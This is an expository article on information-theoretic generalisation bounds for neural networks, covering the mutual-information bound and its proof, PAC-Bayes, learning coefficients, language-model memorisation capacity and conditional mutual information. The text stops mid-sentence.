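# Information-theoretic generalisation bounds for neural networks and their dependence on parameter count

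## Generalisation error and the basic mutual-information bound

Generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to perform as well on new data as on its training examples. Information-theoretic generalisation bounds are theorems that limit how far the two performances can differ, based on how much information the trained model contains about those examples. A training procedure that learns a general pattern would produce much the same model from a different batch of examples, while one that memorises leaves traces of its particular batch in the model. Researchers gave this idea its present mathematical form between 2015 and 2017, and much of the interest since then has come from neural networks, which are too large for older theory to handle.

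A training set S contains n examples drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. A learning algorithm, which may make random choices, takes S and returns weights W. For a neural network, W is a list of d numbers, where d is the parameter count. A loss function scores weights w on an example, for instance 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The training loss L(w,S) is the average score over the n training examples, and the population loss L(w) is the expected score on a fresh example. The generalisation error, or gap, is L(w) − L(w,S). A classifier that mislabels 2% of its training images and 9% of new ones has a gap of 7 percentage points. The training loss can be computed from S, but the population loss depends on the unknown distribution. Adding an upper bound on the gap to the training loss gives an upper bound on the population loss.

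### Why capacity is the wrong thing to count

Classical learning theory bounds the gap for every model in a class at once. Its best-known measure of the richness of a class is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds*, give the standard result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no model in a class of VC dimension V has a gap above √(C(V + log(1/δ))/n), where C is a constant. This bound holds for any data and any algorithm, but it is useful only when n is well above V. Rademacher complexity, a later refinement, measures how well the best model in the class can match coin-flip labels on the actual training inputs.

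Modern networks are usually overparameterised, with more adjustable parameters than training examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how poorly the classical measures work for such networks. They trained a small version of the Inception image classifier, with 1,649,402 parameters, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories. Without explicit regularisation, the network correctly labelled all the training images and 85.75% of the test images. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same settings. The network again reached 100% on the training set, but only 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing gives. The gap between training and test accuracy grew from roughly 14 percentage points to roughly 90, although the architecture, parameter count and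 optimiser had not changed.

A bound that depends on those three things alone therefore cannot be useful here. If it holds for all data distributions, it must also cover the random labels, so it cannot go below about 0.9, which is too loose to explain the network that got 86% of its test images right. Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum for a class that can fit random labels. Uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the loss, does take the algorithm into account but, as Zhang and colleagues point out, ignores how the labels are distributed. The usual remedies against overfitting did not make much difference either. Inception still fitted the random labels with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though another network, AlexNet, did not. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still found no satisfactory explanation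 of why such networks generalise.

A useful bound must therefore contain a quantity that changes when the labels change.

### Four definitions

The quantity comes from information theory. Logarithms here are natural, so information comes in nats; one bit is 0.693 nats.

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) measures how far a probability distribution P departs from another, Q. It is the average, under P, of log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero only when P and Q are the same, and infinite if an outcome has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.511 nats. Swapping P and Q gives 0.368 nats, so the divergence is not symmetric and is not a distance in the usual sense.

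The mutual information I(A;B) is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of A and B and the product of their marginal distributions, which is the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. If B copies a fair coin flip A but gets it wrong one time in ten, I(A;B) is 0.368 nats, compared with 0.693 for a perfect copy and zero for an unrelated flip. In learning, the two variables are the weights W and the training set S. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) interprets a low I(W;S) as a sign that the algorithm is stable, meaning that it returns similar outputs from different training sets.

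Under the data-processing inequality, processing a variable cannot increase the information it carries about another. Copying the noisy copy again, with the same error rate, reduces the information about the original flip from 0.368 to 0.222 nats. Likewise, rounding a network's weights after training, or adding noise to them, cannot increase their mutual information with S.

A random variable X is σ-sub-Gaussian if log E[exp(λ(X − E[X]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every real λ, so its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Every loss between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2. Averaging n independent copies of X reduces the parameter to σ/√n, just as it would reduce a standard deviation.

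### The bound and its proof

The mutual-information bound began in statistics, with Russo and Zou's *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015). They considered an analyst who computes m estimates from a dataset and then uses their values to decide which one to report, for example the one gene out of 2,000 whose activity correlates best with weight loss. Estimates chosen this way tend to be too high by chance. Russo and Zou proved that the resulting bias is at most σ√(2I), where I is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates. If the estimates are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the analyst always reports the largest, then I = log m and the bound is σ√(2 log m). The true bias approaches this value as m grows, so the bound is nearly tight in this case when m is large.

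Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, carried this over to learning, including models whose weights range over a continuum. The estimates become the training losses of all the candidate weights, the reported one belongs to the trained model, and the bias becomes the gap. If the loss on a random example is σ-sub-Gaussian for each fixed w, then

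|E[L(W) − L(W,S)]| ≤ √(2σ² I(W;S)/n),

and for a loss between 0 and 1 the right-hand side is √(I(W;S)/(2n)). This is the input-output bound. A direct translation of Russo and Zou would use the information between W and the collection of training losses, which by the data-processing inequality is never larger than I(W;S). Xu and Raginsky preferred I(W;S) because it is much easier to evaluate.

The proof is short, and later bounds reuse most of it. For weights fixed in advance, the training loss is an average of n independent terms with mean L(w), and standard results limit how far it can stray from that mean. Those results no longer apply when an algorithm chooses W using S. The proof therefore compares the real situation with a hypothetical one in which W has the same distribution but is independent of the training set. The expected gap is zero in the hypothetical situation. Banerjee and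 Montúfar (2021), in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*, write the real expected gap as the difference between the expected training losses in the two situations, and I(W;S) as the KL divergence between the two joint distributions of weights and training set.

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality converts an expectation in one situation into an expectation in the other. For distributions P and Q and any function f for which the last term is finite,

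E_P[f] ≤ D(P‖Q) + log E_Q[exp(f)].

Let P be the real joint distribution of W and S, let Q be the imaginary one, and let f be λ times the gap, for some positive number λ. Then

λ E[gap] ≤ I(W;S) + log E_Q[exp(λ · gap)].

The last term now involves only independent W and S. Hold W at any value w. The gap is then an average of n independent terms with mean zero, so it is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ/√n, and the expectation of exp(λ · gap) is at most exp(λ²σ²/(2n)). Since this is true for every w, it is true on average over W. Substituting and dividing by λ gives

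E[gap] ≤ I(W;S)/λ + λσ²/(2n).

The left side does not contain λ, so we can choose the λ that minimises the right side. As λ increases, the first term falls and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at λ = √(2n I(W;S))/σ, where it is √(2σ² I(W;S)/n). Repeating the argument with negative λ gives the matching lower bound, so the result holds for the absolute value of the gap.

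The square root comes from making f proportional to the gap. For losses between 0 and 1, Hellström and colleagues choose f differently and show that the KL divergence between two biased coins, whose probabilities of heads are the average training loss and the average population loss, is at most I(W;S)/n. Overparameterised networks often reach zero training loss, in which case the average population loss is at most 1 − exp(−I(W;S)/n). This is much tighter than the square-root bound when I(W;S)/n is small.

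### Where the parameter count went

Neither the parameter count d nor the VC dimension appears in these formulas. Model size can affect the bound only through I(W;S), which also depends on the data distribution, the algorithm, n and other aspects of the architecture. For neural networks, I(W;S) tends to grow with d, but the theorem does not require it to.

For a loss between 0 and 1, the square-root bound becomes vacuous, meaning no better than what one knows without it, once I(W;S), the information the weights carry about the training set, reaches 2n nats. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 allows only 0.02 nats per training example. For CIFAR-10, that is 1,000 nats in total, even in a network with 1.6 million parameters. More data tightens the bound only if I(W;S) grows more slowly than n.

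The random-label experiment is a good test of whether I(W;S) is the right quantity to use. Suppose a network reproduces n random labels from ten categories without error. Given the images, its weights determine the labels, so they must contain all the labels' information, and I(W;S) is at least n log 10, or about 2.3 nats per image. The square-root bound then exceeds 1. The zero-training-loss version, evaluated at exactly n log 10 nats, gives 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, which is the error rate of guessing and very nearly what Zhang and colleagues measured. With the true labels, this lower bound on I(W;S) nearly vanishes, because the images already largely determine their labels. I(W;S) can therefore distinguish the two cases, which the VC dimension cannot.

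I(W;S) may still be large for the network trained on true labels, because the weights may hold a great deal of information about the images themselves, or about accidents of the training run that depend on S. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) notes that the bound applies to a wide class of algorithms but is useful only if one can control I(W;S). Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, name this as the main criticism of the whole framework, since the information is often hard to evaluate and the estimates that replace it can be crude enough to make the bound vacuous.

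### A worked example

The following case is small enough to compute by hand. Each example is one flip of a fair coin, and the training set contains n = 3 flips. There are only two models for predicting the next flip, "always heads" and "always tails". Both have a population loss of 0.5.

An algorithm that picks the majority side has a training loss of 0 when all three flips agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 1/3 otherwise. Its expected training loss is therefore 0.25, and its expected gap is also 0.25. Its choice is a function of the data and is equally likely to be either side, so I(W;S) = log 2 = 0.693 nats, and the bound is √(0.693/6) = 0.34. If the algorithm picks the minority side by mistake one time in ten, the information falls to 0.368 nats, as with the noisy copy above.

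| Algorithm (n = 3) | I(W;S), nats | Expected training loss | Expected gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the majority side | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Same, with a 10% slip | 0.368 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Ignores the data | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The ratio of the bound to the gap hardly changes as n grows. With 101 flips, the majority rule has a gap of 0.040 and a bound of 0.059. But all three algorithms predict the coin equally well. Low information guarantees a small gap, which is useful only if the training loss is also low.

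The same reasoning covers any finite list of models. Xu and Raginsky note that when an algorithm chooses among k candidates, its choice contains at most log k nats of information about the training data, however it chooses. For a thousand candidates, 10,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the average generalisation gap is at most 0.019.

### PAC-Bayes, and what an average leaves open

The PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") are an older family of results that use the same change from one distribution to another. They date from the late 1990s and the work of David McAllester, John Shawe-Taylor and others. They compare the distribution over weights that the algorithm produces from the training set with a reference distribution Q, usually fixed before anyone sees the data. For a loss between 0 and 1, in the form that Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give, the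 gap averaged over the learned distribution is at most √((D + log(c/δ))/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ, where D is the KL divergence from Q and c is no larger than 2 + √(2n). The average of D over training sets equals I(W;S) plus a penalty for choosing Q badly, which is zero when Q is the learned distribution averaged over all possible training sets. I(W;S) is therefore the expected KL divergence under the best possible Q. In the coin example, the best Q puts half its weight on each side, and the average of D for the majority rule is 0.693 nats. If Q instead puts 0.9 on heads, the average is 1.204 nats, and the extra 0.511 is the divergence between the fair and the biased coin computed earlier. *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) had already identified the averaged distribution as the optimal choice for a bound in expectation, but it can't be computed in practice because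 it depends on the unknown data distribution.

A PAC-Bayes bound holds with high probability for the observed training set, though it still averages over the weights that the algorithm might draw from it. This guarantee is useful, but it complicates the choice of λ. In the proof above, we could tune λ without a correction because everything was an expectation. When the bound holds only with probability 1 − δ for each λ, choosing the best λ after seeing the data requires a correction, and Banerjee and Montúfar identify published results that are wrong because they left it out.

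The input-output bound averages over training sets and the algorithm's random choices, so it does not guarantee a small gap for any one trained network. Positive and negative gaps could cancel in this average, but Xu and Raginsky show that adding log 2 to the information is enough to bound the expected absolute gap. To keep the gap below ε except with probability δ, their theorem requires (8σ²/ε²)(I(W;S)/δ + log(2/δ)) examples, so the information is multiplied by 100 when δ is 1%. For an algorithm with 0.693 nats of information and a loss between 0 and 1, about 35 examples suffice for an average gap of 0.1. Keeping the gap below 0.1 in 99% of cases takes about 14,900 examples by this theorem, whereas 265 would be enough if the weights were independent of the data.

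Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) describes a learning problem and an algorithm whose information stays below a constant number of bits however large n becomes, yet whose true error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/n. For example, an algorithm could ignore its data on almost every run but memorise the whole training set once in every n runs, which takes information proportional to n nats. Averaged over runs, the information is constant and the expected gap is tiny, but a memorising run produces a model that is no good on new data.

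## Why the information in the weights grows with the number of parameters

The parameter count d does not appear in the input-output bound, but I(W;S) usually grows with d. Some of this growth reflects real overfitting, because a model with more parameters can fit more of the chance patterns in its training set, which makes its generalisation gap larger. The rest comes from weights that record details of the training set without affecting the loss. A bit of either kind of information increases the bound by the same amount.

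### The storage ceiling

The crudest limit on I(W;S) comes from the memory used to store the weights. If each weight takes up b bits, a network with d weights has at most 2^(db) possible settings. Mutual information can't exceed the logarithm of that number, so I(W;S) ≤ db bits, or 0.693db nats. The Inception network of Zhang and colleagues has 1.65 million parameters. At 32 bits each, they could hold 52.8 million bits, or 36.6 million nats, which gives a square-root bound of 19 for its 50,000 training images. The bound would fall below 1 only if the weights held less than 0.09 bits each on average.

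W also cannot contain more information about S than S itself contains. This second limit does not depend on d, but it is too high to be useful for images. A CIFAR-10 image takes 24,576 bits before compression (32 × 32 pixels with three 8-bit colour values each), and the generalisation bound becomes vacuous at 2.9 bits per image.

### The (d/2) log n law

Bayesian statistics has long studied how much of this room a typical parameter uses. In the Bayesian setting, the true parameter vector θ is drawn from a prior distribution, and the n examples in S are drawn from the distribution that θ specifies. The learner uses the examples to update the prior to a posterior distribution. Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, showed that the KL divergence between the true distribution of the n examples and the average of their possible distributions, weighted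 by the prior, grows as (d/2) log n + c, where c does not depend on n. Averaged over θ, this divergence is the mutual information I(θ;S). If an algorithm draws its weights W at random from the posterior, (W,S) has the same joint distribution as (θ,S), so I(W;S) equals I(θ;S) and also grows as (d/2) log n.

A parameter's standard error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. If the parameter could initially lie anywhere in a range of width 1, the posterior after n examples has a width of about 1/√n, so the data have identified one of roughly √n distinguishable values. This takes log √n = ½ log n nats per parameter, or (d/2) log n nats for d parameters. With n = 50,000, the leading term is 5.4 nats, or 7.8 bits, per parameter. *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (2026) describes this term as the penalty for not knowing the parameter.

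The law holds for regular statistical models. *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (Banerjee, 2025) lists sufficient conditions. The dimension d stays fixed while n grows, and different parameter vectors give different data distributions. The Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the data distinguish neighbouring parameter values, also stays well away from zero in every direction. An overparameterised network has more parameters than examples, so the figure of 7.8 bits is not a prediction for Inception.

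Even in simple models, the parameter count d can greatly overstate how much the data determine. In linear regression with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the information is ½ Σ log(1 + s_j), where s_j is the signal-to-noise ratio in the j-th independent direction. A direction with a ratio of 10,000 contributes 4.6 nats and one with a ratio of 0.01 contributes 0.005, so a thousand of the weak directions add about as much as one strong one. If the ratios fall off fast enough, the total information is finite even with infinitely many parameters. Banerjee therefore defines an effective dimension, 2I(θ;S)/log n, which approaches d in a regular model but can be far smaller in other models.

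### Redundant weights and the learning coefficient

Neural networks are not regular, however much data they have. If a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, does not change the output either. Such models are called singular. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) builds on Sumio Watanabe's theory of them, in which a number λ, the learning coefficient, replaces d/2. λ is at most d/2 and can be much smaller.

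Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of weights whose population loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. Near the bottom of an ordinary d-dimensional bowl, the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Lau and colleagues compare two losses, each with two weights. For w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, as in a regular model. For w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero along both axes, λ is only 1/4.

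A sample of n examples is enough to distinguish losses that differ by about 1/n. The posterior therefore concentrates on a region whose share of the original volume is about n^(−λ), and specifying that region takes about λ log n nats. With 50,000 examples, this is 10.8 nats for the first loss and 2.7 for the second, although both have two parameters.

Exact values of λ are known only for some special architectures. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound on λ for networks with one hidden layer. In its formula, each further contribution to λ uses up more of the redundant hidden units' input weights than the one before. For example, a network with one input, one output, no bias terms and 1,000 hidden units that use the smooth "swish" activation function has 2,000 weights, so d/2 is 1,000. If a network with a single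 hidden unit could have generated the data, the formula gives λ ≤ 17.1. This case is very favourable because 999 of the units are unnecessary. The bound matches earlier exact results for networks with one input, but it is too high for some linear networks with two or more inputs.

For larger networks, researchers estimate λ numerically. The method of Lau and colleagues samples weights near a trained network's solution by taking gradient steps with added random noise, then multiplies the average rise in training loss by n/log n. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested it on deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with nothing nonlinear between them. Theory gives the true λ for these networks, and the estimates matched it for networks of up to 100 million parameters. No such check exists for deep nonlinear networks, because their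 true coefficients are unknown.

Estimates for nonlinear networks show that λ depends on more than size. When Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy, although the architecture stayed the same and most runs reached a training loss near zero. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) found that estimates of λ closely track how far one can compress the Pythia language models, for instance by storing their weights less precisely.

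None of this measures I(W;S) for a network trained in the usual way. The λ log n law describes a Bayesian posterior in the limit of many examples, whereas ordinary training returns a single weight vector. λ measures only the information needed to locate the region of low loss. The point in that region where training stops may also depend on S, and I(W;S) includes that dependence.

### Exact weights carry infinite information

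The extreme case is an algorithm that returns exact real numbers. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) studies one simple enough to solve completely. The training set is n points drawn from a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, here with mean zero and variance 1 in each coordinate. The learner does not know the mean and estimates it with the sample average W. The loss on a point z is the squared distance ‖W − z‖².

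Each coordinate of W has variance 1/n around the true mean. A new point is independent of W, so the expected population loss is d(1 + 1/n). The training points lie closer to W because W is their average, and their expected loss is d(1 − 1/n). The gap is therefore 2d/n, which is 0.2 for 100 points in 10 dimensions.

I(W;S), on the other hand, is infinite. S determines W exactly, and W can take a continuum of values, so the training set fixes infinitely many decimal places of W. The input-output bound would also fail here because, as Bu and colleagues point out, the squared loss has no single sub-Gaussian constant that works for all w. Its variance grows without limit as w moves away from the data.

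The information in the weights can be infinite even when a model has only one parameter. Hellström and colleagues describe a classifier that assigns the label 1 to every number above a threshold. The threshold is its only parameter, and the algorithm sets it to the smallest training input with that label. The VC dimension is 1, so classical theory guarantees a small generalisation gap for moderate n, but I(W;S) is infinite when the inputs are continuous.

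On a real computer, finite precision limits I(W;S) to db bits, for d parameters of b bits each, but this helps little. With a fixed random seed, the trained weights W are a deterministic function of the training set S. If any two different training sets lead to even slightly different weights, then W identifies S, and I(W;S) equals the entropy of S. That entropy is proportional to n, so the bound does not improve with more data. Having more parameters at a given precision makes it easier for every training set to have its own weight vector.

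Random noise blurs the later decimal places. Suppose the algorithm adds independent Gaussian noise of variance τ² to each coordinate of the sample average. Each coordinate is then the sum of a part with variance 1/n that depends on S and a part with variance τ² that does not, and the standard formula for a Gaussian signal in Gaussian noise gives

I(W;S) = (d/2) log(1 + 1/(nτ²)).

The noise raises the training loss and the population loss by the same amount, dτ², so the gap between them remains 2d/n. With d = 10 and n = 100, the gap is 0.2 for any τ.

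| Noise τ (standard deviation) | I(W;S), nats | Expected gap | Rise in population loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 69.1 | 0.2 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.01 | 23.1 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 10 |

The gap does grow with d, because each coordinate contributes 2/n, so any correct bound for this problem must grow at least in proportion to d. The infinity in the first row is spurious, as is most of the 69 nats in the second. The sample average is uncertain by about 0.1 in each coordinate, so digits far beyond the first decimal place carry no useful information about the mean, and removing them barely makes the estimate worse. In the last row, the information can be as low as 0.05 nats with a gap of 0.2 only because the noise moves W so far from the data that the loss varies much more from point to point, which increases the σ in the bound.

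In a slightly different version of the problem, the loss counts only the first coordinate, while the algorithm still returns all d averages. The gap is then 2/n for any d, but the information is still (d/2) log(1 + 1/(nτ²)), so the bound grows with d even though the gap does not. An overparameterised network may be closer to this version, since its weights can move in many directions with little effect on the output.

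The row with τ = 0.1 also helps explain the (d/2) log n law. Here τ² = 1/n, which is the noise a Bayesian learner would add, because with a nearly flat prior a draw from the posterior is the sample average plus noise of variance 1/n. Its information about S is (d/2) log 2, or 0.35 nats per parameter, for every n. The log n is missing because the true mean is fixed. In Clarke and Barron's setting the mean is random, so the weights also carry information about the mean. If the mean has a standard Gaussian prior, the posterior draw holds 23.1 nats about the 100 points, of which 19.6 concern the mean and 3.4 concern random variation in the sample.

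The input-output bound holds the data distribution fixed, so it includes only the 3.4 nats. A PAC-Bayes bound that uses the prior as its reference distribution includes the larger amount, because the prior has to spread its probability over all the values the mean might have had.

### How much language models can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, make the same division for language models. They define unintended memorisation as the information that the weights carry about the training set once the true data distribution is fixed, and they count the rest as generalisation. Much of the information that a model of English contains about its training text is grammar and common facts, which the model could have learned equally well from another sample of English. This knowledge does not make the training loss lower than the loss on new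 text. For a fixed data distribution, I(W;S) is exactly the unintended part.

Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers on random strings, which offer nothing to generalise. Each string had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. They measured memorisation as the number of bits saved by encoding the strings with the trained model's probabilities. The total saving rose as they enlarged the dataset, then levelled off. For models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, this maximum was close to proportional to the parameter count, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 complete strings.

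The saving is, on average, a lower bound on I(W;S), since no code based on the weights can save more than the information they contain. Experiments therefore show that, for random data, this information grows in proportion to d once the dataset is large enough to fill the model. The generalisation gap is also large for random data, because nothing in the training strings helps to predict new ones. Numerical precision had much less effect than model size. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights doubles the memory, but the average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

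The figure can vary between experiments. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied a similar method to another family of transformers and obtained 0.785 bits per parameter, with a 95% interval of 0.766 to 0.825. Their models had two layers and between about 5,500 and 21,000 parameters, and had to learn a random label for each of 1,000 to 9,300 random inputs. Song and Ye trained with strong weight decay and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network; both tend to discourage memorisation. They also counted only the information in the labels, whereas Morris and colleagues counted every token. The experiments differ in so many ways that the reason for the more than fourfold difference in capacity is unclear.

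At either figure, the bound is far too large to be useful. Take a network with d = 1,000,000 parameters, n = 50,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1. At 3.6 bits per parameter, I(W;S) would be 2.5 million nats and the bound would be √(2,500,000/100,000), or about 5. At 0.785 bits per parameter, it would be 2.3. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, I(W;S) could be no more than 1,000 nats, or about 0.0014 bits per parameter, which is 2,500 times less than the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured. A network that filled that capacity would need about 125 training examples per parameter for a bound of 0.1.

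Measured capacity is the most that a model stored when its training data left it nothing else to learn, so it does not estimate I(W;S) for a network trained on ordinary data. A network that learns from true labels may memorise far less. I(W;S) could also exceed the measured capacity, for two reasons. Song and Ye describe their maxima as storage that the models achieved, and another training method might achieve more. The weights could also contain information that does not show up in the model's predictions, and only the storage limit of db bits is sure to bound that information.

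Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real text. They could not specify the true distribution of English, so they substituted a reference model trained on much more text, and counted as unintended memorisation only what the smaller model could encode better than the reference. Memorisation of individual samples increased with the number of parameters and decreased as the training set grew. This suggests that parameter count still matters for natural data, although the weights may store far less information per example than their capacity would allow. A generalisation bound requires an upper limit on the information in the weights, but these measurements, too, give only a lower limit.

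### Why I(W;S) is so hard to estimate

Estimating I(W;S) directly from repeated training runs would avoid these arguments, but it is impractical for any sizeable network because it requires many independent pairs of a training set and the resulting weights. Nadjahi, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) observe in *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* that every sample of W requires a complete training run, and that the number of samples needed generally grows exponentially with the dimension. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 amount to a single sample of S, so a thousand independent training sets of that size would take 50 million images.

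McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. Their result covers any method that takes N independent pairs and returns a lower bound on the mutual information that holds with probability at least 99% for every possible distribution. If N is at least 50, then with probability at least 96% that bound is no larger than 2 log N + 5, whatever the true value. Each training run gives one pair, so a thousand runs can certify at most 19 nats, and a million at most 33. Certifying 1,000 nats would take about 10^216 runs.

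The proof uses the birthday paradox. N samples drawn from many more than N² equally likely values will probably all be different, just as they would be if there were infinitely many values. For any distribution with high entropy, one can therefore construct a second distribution that has only a few times N² possible values but whose samples are very hard to tell apart from those of the original. The second distribution has an entropy of only about 2 log N, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. A method that is reliable for every distribution must be reliable for the second one, so it cannot give a value above about 2 log N for the original either.

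This problem affects a popular family of estimators that train a neural network to maximise the right-hand side of a rearranged Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which also proves the input-output bound. The exponential term in the inequality can depend almost entirely on events too rare to appear in the sample. McAllester and Stratos found an error in a published proof that one such estimator, MINE, needs only a moderate number of samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that a high-confidence lower bound on the information requires a sample size exponential in the information.

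Generalisation bounds need an upper limit on I(W;S). The theorem does not cover upper limits, but samples alone cannot provide a useful one. Suppose that the weights from N training runs look unrelated to the data. They would look the same if W were a thoroughly scrambled function of S, as long as no training set occurred twice, and the information could then be as large as the storage ceiling. Ruling this out requires some knowledge of the algorithm.

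McAllester and Stratos note that one can avoid their result by making assumptions about the distribution, and they propose an estimator that subtracts one estimated entropy from another. It gave realistic values in their experiments, but it is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound. The Gaussian mean problem needed no estimation because the distribution of W given S was known exactly. Researchers working on neural networks often try to recreate that situation by adding noise of a known size or restricting the weights to a smaller set.

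## Measuring information per sample and against a ghost sample

The training loss is an average of n terms, each involving a single training example, so information in the weights that concerns only combinations of examples cannot affect the expected gap. Bu and colleagues therefore replaced I(W;S) with I(W;Z_i), the information that the weights contain about one example Z_i.

### One example at a time

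If the loss is σ-sub-Gaussian for each fixed w, the individual-sample bound is

|E[L(W) − L(W,S)]| ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2σ² I(W;Z_i)).

The proof applies the input-output argument once for each training example Z_i, treating Z_i as a training set of size one and the other n − 1 examples as part of the algorithm's randomness.

This bound is never worse than the input-output bound. By the chain rule, I(W;S) is the sum over i of the information that W gives about Z_i once Z_1 to Z_{i−1} are known. Because the examples are independent, knowing the earlier ones never makes W less informative about the next, so I(W;S) is at least the sum of the I(W;Z_i). The comparison then follows because an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. The individual-sample bound can also be strictly better. Suppose the examples are fair coin flips and W records only whether the number of heads is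 odd. Then I(W;S) is log 2, but for n ≥ 2 W gives no information about any single flip, so the individual-sample bound is zero, as is the expected gap for any bounded loss.

The bound can also be finite when I(W;S) is infinite. In the Gaussian mean problem, the whole training set fixes every decimal place of the sample average, but a single example does not, because the other n − 1 act as noise. Bu and colleagues calculate that

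I(W;Z_i) = (d/2) log(n/(n − 1)),

which is about d/(2n). Summed over all the examples, this is only about d/2 nats. They also need the loss to be well behaved only on average over W, not for every fixed w, so the squared loss no longer causes trouble. With variance 1 in each coordinate, their bound is about √2·d/√n, while the true gap is 2d/n. For d = 100 and n = 10,000, the bound is 1.41 and the gap is 0.02.

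The bound has the right dependence on d but the wrong rate in n. One factor of √d comes from the information and another from the loss, whose fluctuations grow with the number of coordinates. If only the first coordinate counts towards the loss, the second factor disappears but the first remains, so parameters that have no effect on the loss still loosen the bound. The same calculation then gives a bound of about √(2d/n), or 0.14 in this example, while the true gap is 2/n, or 0.0002.

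Whether the individual-sample bound has the right rate in n depends on the problem. In another of Bu and colleagues' examples, W is a direction in the plane, and the loss on a Gaussian point is minus the point's component along W. All directions are equally good, so the learner's choice depends only on noise, and the gap is √(π/(2n)). Although I(W;S) is again infinite, I(W;Z_i) is close to π/(4n) for large n, which makes the individual-sample bound equal to the true gap to leading order. In the mean problem, the population loss is curved around its minimum, so an error of order 1/√n in W raises the loss by only about 1/n, but the square root keeps the bound at order 1/√n.

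I(W;Z_i) is easier to estimate than I(W;S) because it involves one example instead of n. For logistic regression with two weights, Bu and colleagues estimated it from 5,000 independent training runs, and the resulting bound fell with n much as the true gap did. The method does not extend to networks, because the mean squared error in the guarantee they cite shrinks as the number of runs to the power −2/(2d + 1). Halving that error takes about 6 times as many runs when d = 2, and about 2^1000 times as many when d = 1,000.

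I(W;Z_i) can also be infinite. The threshold classifier from earlier places its threshold exactly at the smallest training input with label 1. Each example has some chance of being that input, and if the inputs are continuous, the threshold then reveals infinitely many digits of it.

### Building the supersample

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, avoid this problem by asking how well an observer could recognise the training examples from the weights, instead of how well the observer could reconstruct them. Their construction exists only in the analysis:

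1. Draw 2n examples independently from the data distribution and arrange them in n pairs. These pairs are the supersample.
2. Flip a fair coin for each pair to pick one of its two examples. The picked examples form the training set S, and the rest form the ghost sample.
3. Train on S as usual to obtain W.
4. Give an observer the supersample and W, but not the coin flips U = (U_1, …, U_n).

The conditional mutual information (CMI) is I(W;U | supersample), the amount that W adds to the observer's knowledge of the flips. S still consists of n independent draws, so the construction changes nothing about the algorithm or its gap. For a loss between 0 and 1,

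|E[L(W) − L(W,S)]| ≤ √(2·CMI/n).

The proof again uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. The expected gap equals the expected difference between the average losses on the ghost sample and on the training set. In the hypothetical situation, fresh coin flips, independent of W, decide which example in each pair counts as the training one. Each pair then contributes a loss difference between −1 and 1 whose random sign makes it average to zero. The inequality therefore bounds the expected gap by CMI/λ + λ/(2n) for every λ > 0, and minimising over λ gives the stated bound.

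For the same number of nats, this is twice the input-output bound, because the difference between two losses has twice the range of one loss. In return, CMI is never larger than I(W;S). W depends on the supersample and the flips only through S, so

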